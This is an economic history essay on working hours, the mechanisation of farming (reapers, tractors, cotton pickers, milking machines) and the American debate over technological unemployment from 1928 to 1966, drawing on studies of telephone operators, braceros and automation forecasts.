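An average man and an average woman together worked 106.5 hours a week in 1930 and 106.9 in 1970. In those forty years, most American homes acquired a refrigerator and a washing machine. Higher standards are a good explanation for where the saved time went, but the totals don't distinguish their effect from that of other causes, such as the disappearance of servants.

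### Why people kept working

In 2008 the economists Pecchi and Piga published *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays on what had gone wrong with the forecast. The simplest explanation is that people wanted more things. By 2011 Britain could have had Keynes's short week if people had accepted a lower standard of living. If everyone had cut their hours in proportion, so that men worked 15 a week, and had still produced as much per hour, the standard of living would have been about 2.2 times that of 1931, or roughly that of the mid-1960s. Few people would accept that now, partly because they would have to do without most later inventions.

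Keynes partly anticipated another explanation. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from those they feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He admitted that the second kind might never be satisfied, but based his forecast on the first. If people work partly to keep up with each other, growth can't satisfy them, because everyone else is getting richer too. Anyone who cuts their hours alone falls behind, so people may never get a shorter week without a law or a union agreement, even if they would all prefer one. This fits the history of the eight-hour day fairly well.

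Inequality could have kept working hours long in two ways. If most of the growth had gone to a few people, the rest could not have afforded to work less. That is hard to believe for Britain as a whole between 1931 and 2011, when average consumption rose 4.7-fold. Inequality may also encourage people to work longer, because a promotion is worth more where pay gaps are wide. Huberman and Minns found some support for this in the United States and Canada before 1900, where wider pay gaps went with longer hours. But wider gaps went with shorter hours in Belgium, Denmark, Britain and Italy, and they found no link in five other countries.

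Commuting time and employers' fixed costs help explain why people took their free time in whole days. A worker who travels for an hour a day gives up four hours to work a three-hour shift. Huberman and Minns think short journeys to work are one reason that Americans, Canadians and Australians came to work longer hours than Europeans. For employers, hiring and training two people for 20 hours a week each costs more than hiring and training one for 40, and so does insuring them where the employer pays for health cover. Commuting and these costs would discourage a 15-hour week even if many people wanted one, but they would not prevent a much longer holiday or a three-day week.

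Finally, some people like their jobs. The Roots of Progress argues that people need things to do and that work has psychological value. Crafts's figures for British men partly fit this. In 1974 highly educated men did an average of 320 minutes of paid work a day, counting all seven days of the week, while men with little education did 356. By 2014 the highly educated, who could best afford leisure, did more paid work than men with little education, 332 minutes against 318. They may have enjoyed their work more, or they may have had more pay and promotion to lose by working less.

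People can enjoy their work and still be content without it, though Keynes feared they would be miserable. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015, people aged 70, most of whom had retired, rated their satisfaction with life at 7.85 out of 10, higher than people of any age between 20 and 65.

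## Farm machinery and the farm worker, 1840–1975

In 1800 almost nine in ten American workers farmed. By 2000 fewer than one in fifty did, and they grew food for a population about fifty times as large. No other occupation has lost so large a share of a country's workers. Machines contributed to this change, as did better seed and fertiliser.

### Fewer farmers, but not at first

| Year | Share of US workers in farming | US farm workers |
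|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 87% | no figure |
| 1850 | 50% | 4.5 million |
| 1900 | 41% | 11.7 million |
| 1930 | 22% | 10.6 million |
| 1970 | 4% | 3.5 million |
| 2000 | 2% | 2.5 million |

These figures come from several series that define farm work a little differently. *Composition of the U.S. Labor Force over History* gives the shares for 1800 and 1850, the economist Stanley Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* gives the counts up to 1930, and Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005* provides the last two counts.

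Farming's share of workers fell throughout the period, but the number of farm workers more than doubled in the second half of the nineteenth century and peaked at about 11.8 million in 1910. Counting farm jobs would therefore not have revealed any displacement for some seventy years after the first harvesting machines.

British workers had left farming earlier. About a third of them farmed in 1801, about a fifth in 1851 and less than a tenth in 1901, compared with roughly 1 per cent now. The number of farm workers also fell, from 2 million in 1851 to 1.4 million in 1901, partly because Britain bought so much of its grain from the new American farms.

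### Reapers and combines

In the 1830s, growing 100 bushels of wheat in the United States took 250 to 300 hours of labor, according to *History of American Agriculture*. Farmers scattered the seed by hand, cut the crop with sickles and threshed it with flails. By 1890, the same amount took 40 to 50 hours (Oppold, 2025, *American Agriculture History Minute*). It required about five acres at both dates, so the saving came from working each acre faster rather than from higher yields.

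The harvest had been the hardest part of farming to speed up. Ripe wheat soon drops its grain, so a family had little reason to sow more than it could cut in a couple of weeks. Cyrus McCormick patented his reaper in 1834, and farmers bought reapers in large numbers from the 1850s. Horses pulled the machine, which cut the wheat with a moving blade. People still had to tie the cut wheat into sheaves, stack them and thresh them. By the 1880s mechanical binders were tying the sheaves, and threshing machines were already beating out the grain, as they had in England. The combine cut and threshed in one pass, so workers only had to drive it and haul the grain away. Big farms in California used horse-drawn combines before 1900, and wheat growers on the Great Plains took up tractor-drawn ones in the 1920s.

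Oppold reports that the labour needed to produce 100 bushels of corn fell by about half between 1850 and 1890, from 75–90 hours to 35–40, thanks to better ploughs and harrows and a planter that sowed two rows at once. The saving was limited because people still picked the ears by hand.

Farm machines reduced the work needed to feed each person, but total farm work did not fall at first, even though people do not eat much more bread when its price drops. The American population more than tripled between 1850 and 1900, foreign buyers took a good deal of the wheat, and there was new land to plough. American farmers stopped expanding their harvested cropland around 1920. After that, a machine that saved an hour of work on an acre was much more likely to reduce total farm work by an hour.

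### The tractor

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous. They could plough and harrow but not weed between rows of growing plants, so a farmer who bought one still needed his horses. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how manufacturers gradually removed this limit. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could cultivate row crops, and it could also power the implements it pulled. By 1940, general-purpose models like it made up 85 per cent of sales. The economist Daniel Gross likewise finds that the range of jobs tractors could do limited how far they spread.

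The tractor also eliminated a lot of the work of looking after horses, which need feeding and cleaning out even when there is nothing to plough. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that, compared with the years around 1920, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work in 1944 and another 760 million hours of animal care.

For later years Olmstead and Rhode had to make their own estimate. They admit it is partly arbitrary, because farmers bought combines and cotton pickers along with tractors, and no one can say exactly how many hours each machine saved. They credited tractors with three-quarters of the hours saved before the harvest and none of those saved during it. On that basis, tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours a year by 1960. At 2,000 hours per worker, that was the work of 1.72 million people, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Farm workers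 usually worked between 1,640 and 1,790 hours a year, however, and at 1,700 hours the share rises to about 32 per cent. Most of the fall still had other causes, including the harvesting machines.

Some farmers who never owned a tractor still lost money because of tractors. American horses and mules, in cities as well as on farms, ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but needed only 5 million acres by 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, and Olmstead and Rhode think this almost surely pushed down prices during the 1920s and 1930s. Farming was in trouble from shortly after the First World War until the early 1940s, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States (2006).

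The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, because a farmer who had once bred his own horses and grown their feed now had to buy a tractor and fuel. Olmstead and Rhode reply that tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of farmers' production and living expenses in 1955. But a figure from 1955 is weak evidence about the early 1920s, when prices had collapsed and a loan on a new tractor could well have pushed a farmer into bankruptcy. They also point out that a tractor made a farmer less dependent on hired help, which helped the farmer but hurt the men he used to hire.

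### The Rust brothers' picker

While machines were taking over the wheat harvest, people still picked American cotton by hand. Pickers stooped or knelt as they moved along the rows, pulling the fibre from husks sharp enough to make their fingers bleed. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* puts their pay at a dollar a day or less. Many were sharecroppers, who farmed a plot of a planter's land in return for part of the crop, and a large proportion of sharecroppers were Black families.

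Inventors had been patenting cotton pickers since 1850. Most of the later designs used barbed spindles, which clogged. John Rust, who had picked cotton as a boy in Texas, remembered that dewy cotton stuck to his fingers. He licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found that the cotton wrapped around it. The machine he built with his brother Mack pushed rows of smooth, wet, turning spindles into the plants, then stripped the cotton off the spindles and blew it into a bag.

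On 31 August 1936 Mack Rust showed the picker to hundreds of planters, bankers and officials at Stoneville, Mississippi. In an hour it picked 400 pounds, as much as an average hand picker gathered in four days, according to TIME's *Science* section. (Hand pickers may have been faster than that. Invention & Technology has ten-year-olds picking 150 pounds a day.)

Many Southerners thought the mechanical cotton picker would end their way of life. Oscar Johnston, who managed the world's largest cotton plantation, said that if it succeeded it would be the "death knell for family-size farms and for tenants". A newspaper in Jackson, Mississippi, wanted the picker and its blueprints sunk in the river, and the political boss of Memphis predicted that Tennessee could pass a law against it, as TIME reported. People feared that millions of sharecroppers would lose their work at about the same time and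 move to northern cities, which had no jobs for them during the Depression. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)* describes this prospect as a shock to the whole country. One planter at Stoneville, however, was relieved that he would no longer have to beg people to pick.

The inventors, who were socialists, shared the fear and promised to soften the machine's effect on Black workers. A 1938 newspaper item headed *Cotton Picker* reported that they were setting up a foundation and would each take no more than ten times the pay of their lowest-paid factory worker. It also predicted that the picker would cause a "very great amount of technological unemployment".

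Charles Berry of Greenville, Mississippi, was more cheerful, writing in TIME's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936) that machines would harvest a large proportion of the South's cotton within five years. He thought Black workers should welcome this, because every labour-saving machine so far had eventually raised the living standards of the workers it replaced. But most English hand spinners, for example, were dead before living standards rose much.

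### Why the picker took so long

When Berry's five years ended in 1941, machines picked almost none of the cotton. The Rusts had promised 500 machines for the 1937 season, but they could not raise the money to manufacture them, and John Rust doubted that the picker was sturdy enough to sell. Their company went bankrupt. International Harvester, a large maker of farm machines, spent $5.25 million over two decades on its own picker and had one ready in 1942, when the war had made steel scarce. Its factory in Memphis opened in 1947.

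Even with money and steel available, a planter in 1936 had little reason to buy a machine. TIME's figures allow a rough calculation. A bale takes about 1,500 pounds of cotton with the seeds still in.

- At 100 pounds a day and a dollar a day, picking a bale by hand cost about $15.
- The machine picked 400 pounds an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, so a bale cost less than $4, a saving of about $11.
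- It also picked up leaves and dirt, which lowered the bale's price by $3 to $7.
- After two passes it had still missed 5 to 20 per cent of the cotton. With cotton at about 12 cents a pound, that was worth another $3 to $12.

Before paying for the machine, the planter gained about $5 a bale at best and lost $8 at worst. These results came from a good field at Stoneville, where the crop was about three times as heavy as the national average. Growers expected the machine to do badly on small or hilly plots. Low pay protected the jobs of hand pickers, much as it had protected those of the linen weavers of Ulster.

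The mechanical picker also left the spring work to be done by hand. Between April and June, workers with hoes thinned the young plants and cut out the weeds. A mechanical thinner was selling well in the late 1930s, according to TIME's *Business* section, but weeding by hand went on until chemical weedkillers spread after the war. A planter who still needed twenty families in May had less reason to replace them with a machine for the October picking.

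In 1944 a Mississippi plantation harvested the first commercial cotton crop that machines had handled from planting to baling. By then TIME was calling the change "more evolutionary than revolutionary". The mechanical picker spread through the 1950s, and by the late 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton. The Department of Agriculture estimated that 100 pounds of cleaned cotton took about 42 hours of labour in 1945 and two or three in 1975. The labour needed for wheat also fell, to less than four hours per 100 bushels in 1975.

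### Which came first, the machine or the migration?

Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* reports that the rural Black population of the South fell by 21 per cent between 1940 and 1950. The Memphis factory opened only in 1947, so the mechanical picker cannot have driven out most of these people. Jobs in war industries drew them north, and planters who had lost their hand pickers then began asking for a machine. Some sharecroppers had already lost their plots in the 1930s, when the government paid planters to grow less cotton.

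It is less clear whether migration or mechanization came first after 1950. *Self-Propelled Cotton Picker, 1950*, a museum entry on Rust's later model, credits the machine with cutting the labour of picking by 80 per cent and adding to the migration of the 1950s. A planter might have bought a picker because half his workers had gone to Chicago, and then no longer needed the rest. Jobs elsewhere mainly drove the early migration, while both jobs and eviction probably drove the later migration.

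The 1936 forecast was right that a machine would pick the cotton and end sharecropping, but this happened at least fifteen years later than predicted. The delay changed the outcome, because many of the people the forecast concerned had left for paid work before the machine came. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas concludes that migration "averted social disaster". That may be true of the South as a whole, but it understates the harm to a family still on the plantation in 1955, who lived in the planter's cabin and lost their home along with their work.

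### Braceros and the tomato harvester

A machine can also go unused for years until the supply of workers changes. From 1942 the United States admitted Mexican farm workers, known as *braceros*, on temporary contracts under agreements with Mexico. Their number rose to almost half a million a year. President Kennedy said that they held down the wages of American farm workers, and a sociologist told Congress that extending the programme amounted to repealing the law of supply and demand. The government ended the programme on 31 December 1964 so that Americans would get more farm jobs at better pay.

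A few economists predicted otherwise. Lamar Jones and James Christian wrote in 1965 that more mechanisation would almost completely cancel any rise in wages. William Martin argued the next year that farmers' switch to machines would leave American workers with no lasting benefit.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested these predictions. No one had published a full count of braceros by state, so they assembled one from government archives. They compared farm wages and jobs before and after 1964 in states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955. Other states had few or none.

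Clemens and colleagues calculate that, in a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the seasonal workforce, wages should have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had gone on working as before, and by about 3 per cent if they had only bought more equipment of the kinds they already used. The data rule out both predictions, because farm wages rose after 1964 but no faster in the states that had lost the most braceros than in the others. Farms in those states did not hire more American seasonal workers either.

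Mexican workers without papers could have replaced the braceros without being counted, but this seems unlikely to have happened on a large scale in the first years. The authorities recorded more than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as returning home, and border arrests did not rise sharply. The wage result is firmer than the employment result, because farm employment in states with no braceros was already following a different trend before 1964. The employment result still holds when the comparison leaves out those states.

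What farmers did instead depended on the crop. A tomato harvester had been on sale since the late 1950s. It cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit, and workers riding on the machine picked out the bad tomatoes by hand. It roughly doubled what each worker harvested. Few Californian growers bought it while they could hire braceros. They adopted it very quickly once the programme ended, while growers in Ohio, who had lost no braceros, did not. The machine was too rough for tomatoes sold fresh, so growers mainly used it for those bound for cans and bottles.

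No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus or melons. Clemens and colleagues tracked output of six such crops, and for five of them, output in the states that had used braceros showed a large, lasting fall relative to other states. They describe the evidence that mechanisation kept wages down as only suggestive. But Jones, Christian and Martin predicted the outcome correctly, which few people in this history managed, by asking what an employer would do when labour became scarce.

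Most of those crops still need hand pickers. *Enhancing detection of labor violations in the agricultural sector* notes that American farms growing vegetables, melons, fruit and tree nuts have hired more foreign workers on temporary farm visas because these crops require so much handwork. Rutledge and Maredia (2025) found that Californian farmers' most common response to a shortage of workers is to raise pay, followed by changing how they grow the crop and then by using labour-saving machines.

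### Norway's milkmaids

Norway has the best evidence on what became of displaced farm workers, because its population registers follow individuals for decades. Milking cows by hand was a job for young unmarried women. Norway lifted its restrictions on imported farm equipment in 1951, and during the 1950s the number of milking machines rose from about 6,400 to 40,000. The number of women in hired farm work fell by 80 per cent between 1948 and 1961.

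*Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) follows about 380,000 women who were aged 16 to 25 in a farm-census year between 1930 and 1970. It compares women from districts that had many cows per farm in 1929, and later installed many machines, with women of the same age from districts less suited to dairying.

The machines seem to have lowered young women's incomes at first. Yearly income data start in 1967, so this part of the study covers women who turned 16 in 1970. In their first three years of adult life, those from the more exposed districts had incomes 26 to 36 per cent lower than the rest. After ten years the gap had closed, and after twenty they were earning about 25 per cent more.

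The early loss can reflect more women having no income, not just lower pay, because the measure includes women without incomes and is very sensitive to their number. After three years, the share with no income was 3 percentage points higher in the exposed districts. If the other women earned around 10,000 kroner a year, that difference alone would lower the measure by about a quarter. Some of the women without incomes were at school rather than out of work.

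The evidence for long-run gains is stronger, though the gains were modest. Women from a district with one standard deviation more exposure were later 2 percentage points less likely to work in farming, compared with an average of 9 per cent who did. They were slightly more likely to have moved to a city, finished upper secondary school and found a highly skilled job, and by age 45 they ranked about one percentile higher in income among people born in the same year. Their children also did better at school and earned more. Ager and colleagues found no sign that the dairy districts were already following a different trend in 1900–1910, and the results hold when they account for the spread of tractors.

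Young men in the same districts mostly stayed, because they could find work in construction, fishing or forestry. Over 25 years the women gained about 5 percentiles on them, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026). The men kept their jobs but fell behind because nothing forced them to leave. The abstract of the study's final version, in NHH's *Gender-Biased Technological Change* (2026), attributes this to the cost of moving, which had kept many women on farms when they could have earned more in town.

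This is an unusually good result for farm machinery, but the women were young, and they reached the cities when Norway was hiring teachers, clerks and nurses and had colleges to train them. The study does not follow the older women who had milked for a living. After the hired girls, the farmer's unmarried sisters, aunts and cousins were the next to lose their place on the farm, and a woman of fifty was unlikely to start a degree. For farm wives who stayed, the machine may simply have freed part of the day. *Engines of Empowerment* (Forslund, Meriläinen and Zipfel, 2026) links milking machines to more women in politics, partly through the time the machines saved.

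### Farm jobs and all jobs

American farm employment fell from 9.5 million in 1940 to 2.5 million by 2000, while employment outside farming rose by 96 million. Someone who forecast in 1940 that three-quarters of farm jobs would disappear by the end of the century would have been almost exactly right, but badly wrong to conclude that 7 million people would therefore have no work.

Demand for food was too weak to save farm jobs. But as food became cheaper and incomes rose, Americans spent most of the extra money on houses, cars, medicine and schooling, which took a great many people to provide.

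The pace also helped. Between 1940 and 1970, when the decline was fastest, farming lost about 200,000 jobs a year while the rest of the economy added about 1.2 million, so one new job in six would have been enough for everyone who left. Many people who grew up on farms took other work from the start and never had a farm job to leave, while their parents farmed until they retired.

Some people lost heavily, which these totals don't show. An older farmer with a mortgage had most of his savings in land and most of his skills in farming, and he could lose the use of both when crop prices fell. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the United States would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor. Black sharecroppers usually had no land to sell, and they faced discrimination in jobs and housing when they moved. Schneider and Vipond suggest that parents hurt by past technological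 shocks may have passed their disadvantage on to their children. The milkmaids' children avoided this, but their mothers had access to free schooling and work in a growing public sector. A displaced cotton picker in Mississippi in 1955 did not have equal access to either.

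## Technological unemployment and the automation scare, 1928–1966

American factories produced roughly 50 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with about the same number of workers. People who left farms in those years had to look for work mainly in shops and offices and on building sites. In February 1928 the *New York Times* ran an article headed "March of the machine makes idle hands". The American debate over whether machines caused lasting unemployment continued until about 1966, with a break during the Second World War.

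### Machines and the Depression

By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. The boldest claims that machines were to blame came from Technocracy, a movement led by Howard Scott, who called himself an engineer. From an office at Columbia University, Scott's group charted output, energy use and labour in American industries, and the press reported its figures widely in the winter of 1932–33. Scott wrote that a brickmaker working by hand had never averaged more than 450 bricks a day, while a modern plant could make 400,000 a day for each man it employed.

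Americans used roughly 10 billion bricks in a good year of the 1920s. At Scott's rate, about 100 men working 250 days each could have made them all, but brickworks employed tens of thousands. Readers mistook Scott's description of what an ideal plant might do for a description of existing industry.

The Technocrats concluded that an economy that paid people through jobs could not survive such machines. They wanted engineers to run industry and distribute its products using energy certificates instead of money. Adults would work only from age 25 to 45, for about 660 hours a year, or about 13 hours a week, compared with 15 in Keynes's essay. Columbia cut its ties with the group in January 1933, after critics attacked the figures and Scott's credentials.

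Some workers did lose their jobs to machines in these years. Most cinema musicians, for instance, lost theirs within a few years of the first sound films. But industrial output fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1932, and factories left machines idle as well as workers because they had too few customers. If machines had been taking over the work, the factories would have been busy.

| | 1929 | 1933 | 1937 | 1940 | 1944 | 1948 |
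|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (%) | 3.2 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Average hours worked a year | 2,490 | 2,301 | 2,276 | 2,246 | 2,403 | 2,155 |

The unemployment rates are Stanley Lebergott's estimates, which count people on government relief work as unemployed. The hours come from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

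War spending ended the unemployment. Manufacturers did not scrap any machines to make room for workers. They also did not share out a fixed amount of work, since the average working year grew longer between 1940 and 1944. Unemployment stayed below 4 per cent after most of the roughly 12 million people in the armed forces at the end of the war had come home, so military service alone does not explain the low unemployment. Shorter hours may have helped a little by then.

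Later productivity figures are also evidence against the idea that machines caused the mass unemployment of the 1930s. According to the Commission, output per hour in the private economy rose by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the war and by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. If rising productivity had been the cause, unemployment should have been worse in the post-war decades.

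### Telephone operators and the dial

Telephone operators did lose their work to a machine in this period, and economists have measured their case better than any other. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs did this work. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so about one in seven white women born in America around 1900 worked as an operator at some time.

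The dial let callers connect their own calls. Each turn sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the line reached the right telephone. Inventors had a working system in the 1890s, but American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the network, began to install it only around 1919. Its local companies then converted one city at a time. Each changeover took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

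Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used those dates to measure the machine's effects. They searched AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and found that 261 of 2,845 cities of 100,000 people or fewer had switched to dialling by 1940. They then compared young women's work before and after the switch with the trend in cities that still had operators. Larger cities tended to switch first, so the comparison adjusts for city size. Apart from size, the timing was partly a matter of local accident. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dials in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, got them in 1939.

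The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once, but the drop was hardly visible in national totals. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, and hotels, hospitals and other businesses with their own switchboards added another 35,000 over the twenty years. The network was growing, and the companies still needed experienced women for long-distance calls and enquiries, but they stopped hiring girls. Young, white, American-born women made up over two-thirds of the companies' operators in 1920 and little more than a quarter in 1940.

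Feigenbaum and Gross used online family trees to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had changed to dialling were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later. Those over 25 suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

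These averages are small partly because many of the women would have left to marry anyway. The loss was serious for women who had meant to stay. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that, a year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found other employers, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

Young women who grew up after the change did better. The loss of operators' jobs would by itself have lowered their employment rate by about 0.66 percentage points, but the rate hardly changed. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so some lasting unemployment is possible. But other jobs grew as operators' jobs disappeared. Of every 1,000 young women with jobs, about 15 fewer were operators, while 8 more worked in restaurants and 5 more were typists or secretaries. The youngest mostly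 got the restaurant jobs, which paid less.

Cheaper telephone calls cannot have created these jobs, because the companies usually raised their charges when they brought in dials. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women whom AT&T no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had never employed a secretary before. A doctor's practice, for example, might have hired a stenographer to write up notes on patients. This looks like reinstatement, although census records list only occupations and industries, so they cannot show whether the tasks were new.

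In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the change to telephone dialling and did not recover. Weak demand caused the mass unemployment of the 1930s, and it also made losing a job to a machine much more harmful.

AT&T did not finish converting its network to automatic switching until 1978. In a companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that nearly everything else the company did depended in some way on how operators switched calls, and that automatic switching was at first profitable only in large markets. Connecting a call was a narrow, repetitive task, yet the last manual exchange was not replaced until more than eighty years after automatic switching was invented.

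### Warnings about automation, 1948–1964

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked on automatic gun-aiming during the war, and expected the same principles to make factories automatic. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the brain, at least for routine decisions. A person of average ability might then have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. In 1949 he gave this warning to Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he compared automatic machines to slaves and argued that anyone who competed with them would have to accept a slave's terms. He expected the new machines to take ten to twenty years to become established, and thought the resulting unemployment would make the Depression seem "a pleasant joke".

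Unemployment crept upwards from about 3 per cent after the Korean War ended in 1953, and after each recovery from recession it settled at a higher level than before. Computers were arriving in offices during the same years. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who warned that machines had already transformed farming and manufacturing and now threatened office workers' sorting, filing and calculating.

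Writers adopted the social scientist Donald Michael's word "cybernation" for the combination of automatic machinery and computers. When electrical workers won a 25-hour week in the early 1960s, President Kennedy objected. *Cybernation*, published in *Dissent*, called him naive and argued that the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any work at all.

In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but most of the text was about the first. It argued that computers joined to automatic machines would give almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and that because most people could claim a share of that output only through a job, more and more would be left with no claim. The group therefore wanted the government to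 guarantee every person and family an adequate income as a right. It also proposed large programmes of education, public works and housing during the transition.

According to Modern Age, an American conservative magazine, 34 people signed the document, including Heilbroner, the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and more than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed it within about a year. Another signer, Michael Harrington, feared in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that the disappearance of work could be a catastrophe for people's minds even if machines provided for everyone.

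### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, expected more from computers than the signers did and worried less about jobs. In a 1957 speech, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future".

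Simon's most famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Later writers date it to 1960 or 1965. *This week in The History of AI*, a web page from AIWS.net, correctly credits it to *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Simon reprinted the text in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). The forecast failed badly on either date. By 1985 computers could calculate far faster than any clerk, but no machine could clean a hotel room or look after a child.

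In the same book, Simon argued that people would keep their jobs anyway because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do what it is *relatively* best at. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* cites him for the conclusion that people and machines can both be fully employed, however productive each is.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or give 4 haircuts, while a person can process 5 invoices or give 2 haircuts. The machine is faster at both. But in the time it takes to give one haircut, the machine could process 25 invoices, while a person could process only 2.5. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, more gets done if the machines process invoices and people cut hair.

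Simon expected people to keep their advantage longest in work on rough or unpredictable ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting customers face to face. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thinks Simon's account of how people and machines would divide the work has held up much better than his forecasts about AI.

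Comparative advantage implies that people will still have work, but it does not guarantee any particular wage. If anyone can rent the machine for $2 an hour and a machine haircut costs 50 cents, a barber who gives two haircuts an hour cannot charge more than $1 for an hour's work. If the rent falls to 20 cents, the barber's limit falls to 10 cents. This was Wiener's point about competing with slaves, and comparative advantage does not refute it. Full employment did last for at least part of the twenty years covered by Simon's forecast, but the machines he predicted did not arrive, so his argument that people could live alongside them was never tested.

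In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon also expected average income to double every twenty years, reaching $28,000 in 2006, and told Heilbroner that people would have no trouble spending it. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from population growth, poverty and nuclear weapons. In *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he argued that people alarmed by automation contradicted themselves by predicting both far too much food and people who could not buy it because they had no jobs. The signers of *The Triple Revolution* would have replied that this was why they wanted a guaranteed income.

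### Automation or weak demand?

Economists who blamed automation and those who blamed weak demand mostly agreed on the arithmetic. In his Commentary article *Automation and the State*, Ben Seligman calculated that productivity rose by 3.6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1963. With about 60 million people in private employment, the country needed some 2.1 million new jobs a year to offset this, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. Seligman accepted that output was growing, but thought it was growing too slowly to provide those jobs.

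The Commission generalised this calculation. Unemployment stays level when output growth equals growth in productivity plus growth in the labour force, minus any fall in working hours. For the years after 1966 it expected productivity to grow by 2.8 per cent a year, the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent and hours to fall by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. Output would then need to grow by about 4.3 per cent a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 per cent a year for long.

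The two sides disagreed over whether the government could make output grow that fast. The demand side thought it could do so by cutting taxes or spending more, which would give people the money to buy what the machines could make. Congress passed a large tax cut early in 1964.

| | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment (%) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

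Unemployment fell while computers kept spreading. The war in Vietnam helped, through military spending and by taking young men out of the labour market. But the armed forces were only about 800,000 larger in 1969 than in 1964. If all the extra recruits had been unemployed instead, the 1969 rate would still have been only about 4.4 per cent. Unemployment had also fallen to 4 per cent by the beginning of 1966, before most of the troops went.

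Congress had created the Commission in August 1964, when unemployment was still above 5 per cent. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson took no part in any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. When the members reported in February 1966, they rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much that jobs would become obsolete. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and attributed the high unemployment of the previous decade to "passive public policy".

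Their own figures support their argument more strongly than they noticed. They described productivity as growing unusually fast in the late 1950s, but they also calculated that output, which grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, needed to grow only 0.4 points faster to keep unemployment from rising. With the labour force growing by 1.5 per cent a year and hours falling slowly, this implies that productivity grew by no more than about 2 per cent a year, well below the post-war trend, so unemployment rose while machines were, if anything, replacing labour more slowly than usual.

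A subtler case against automation was that the new jobs required an education that displaced workers did not have. The Commission answered by comparing the labour market to a queue. Employers take the workers they like best from the front, using schooling as a rough way to choose whether or not the job needs it, and reach further back when demand rises. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. This is good evidence that many people whom experts had judged unemployable could do the jobs on offer, although the rates leave out anyone who had stopped looking for work.

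The Commission's forecasts were also sound. It expected no sharp break in technical progress within ten years, because a major discovery still took about fourteen years to reach the market. In a projection prepared for the Commission, government statisticians estimated that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975 if unemployment was 3 per cent. The actual number was about 86 million, even though a recession had pushed unemployment to 8.5 per cent.

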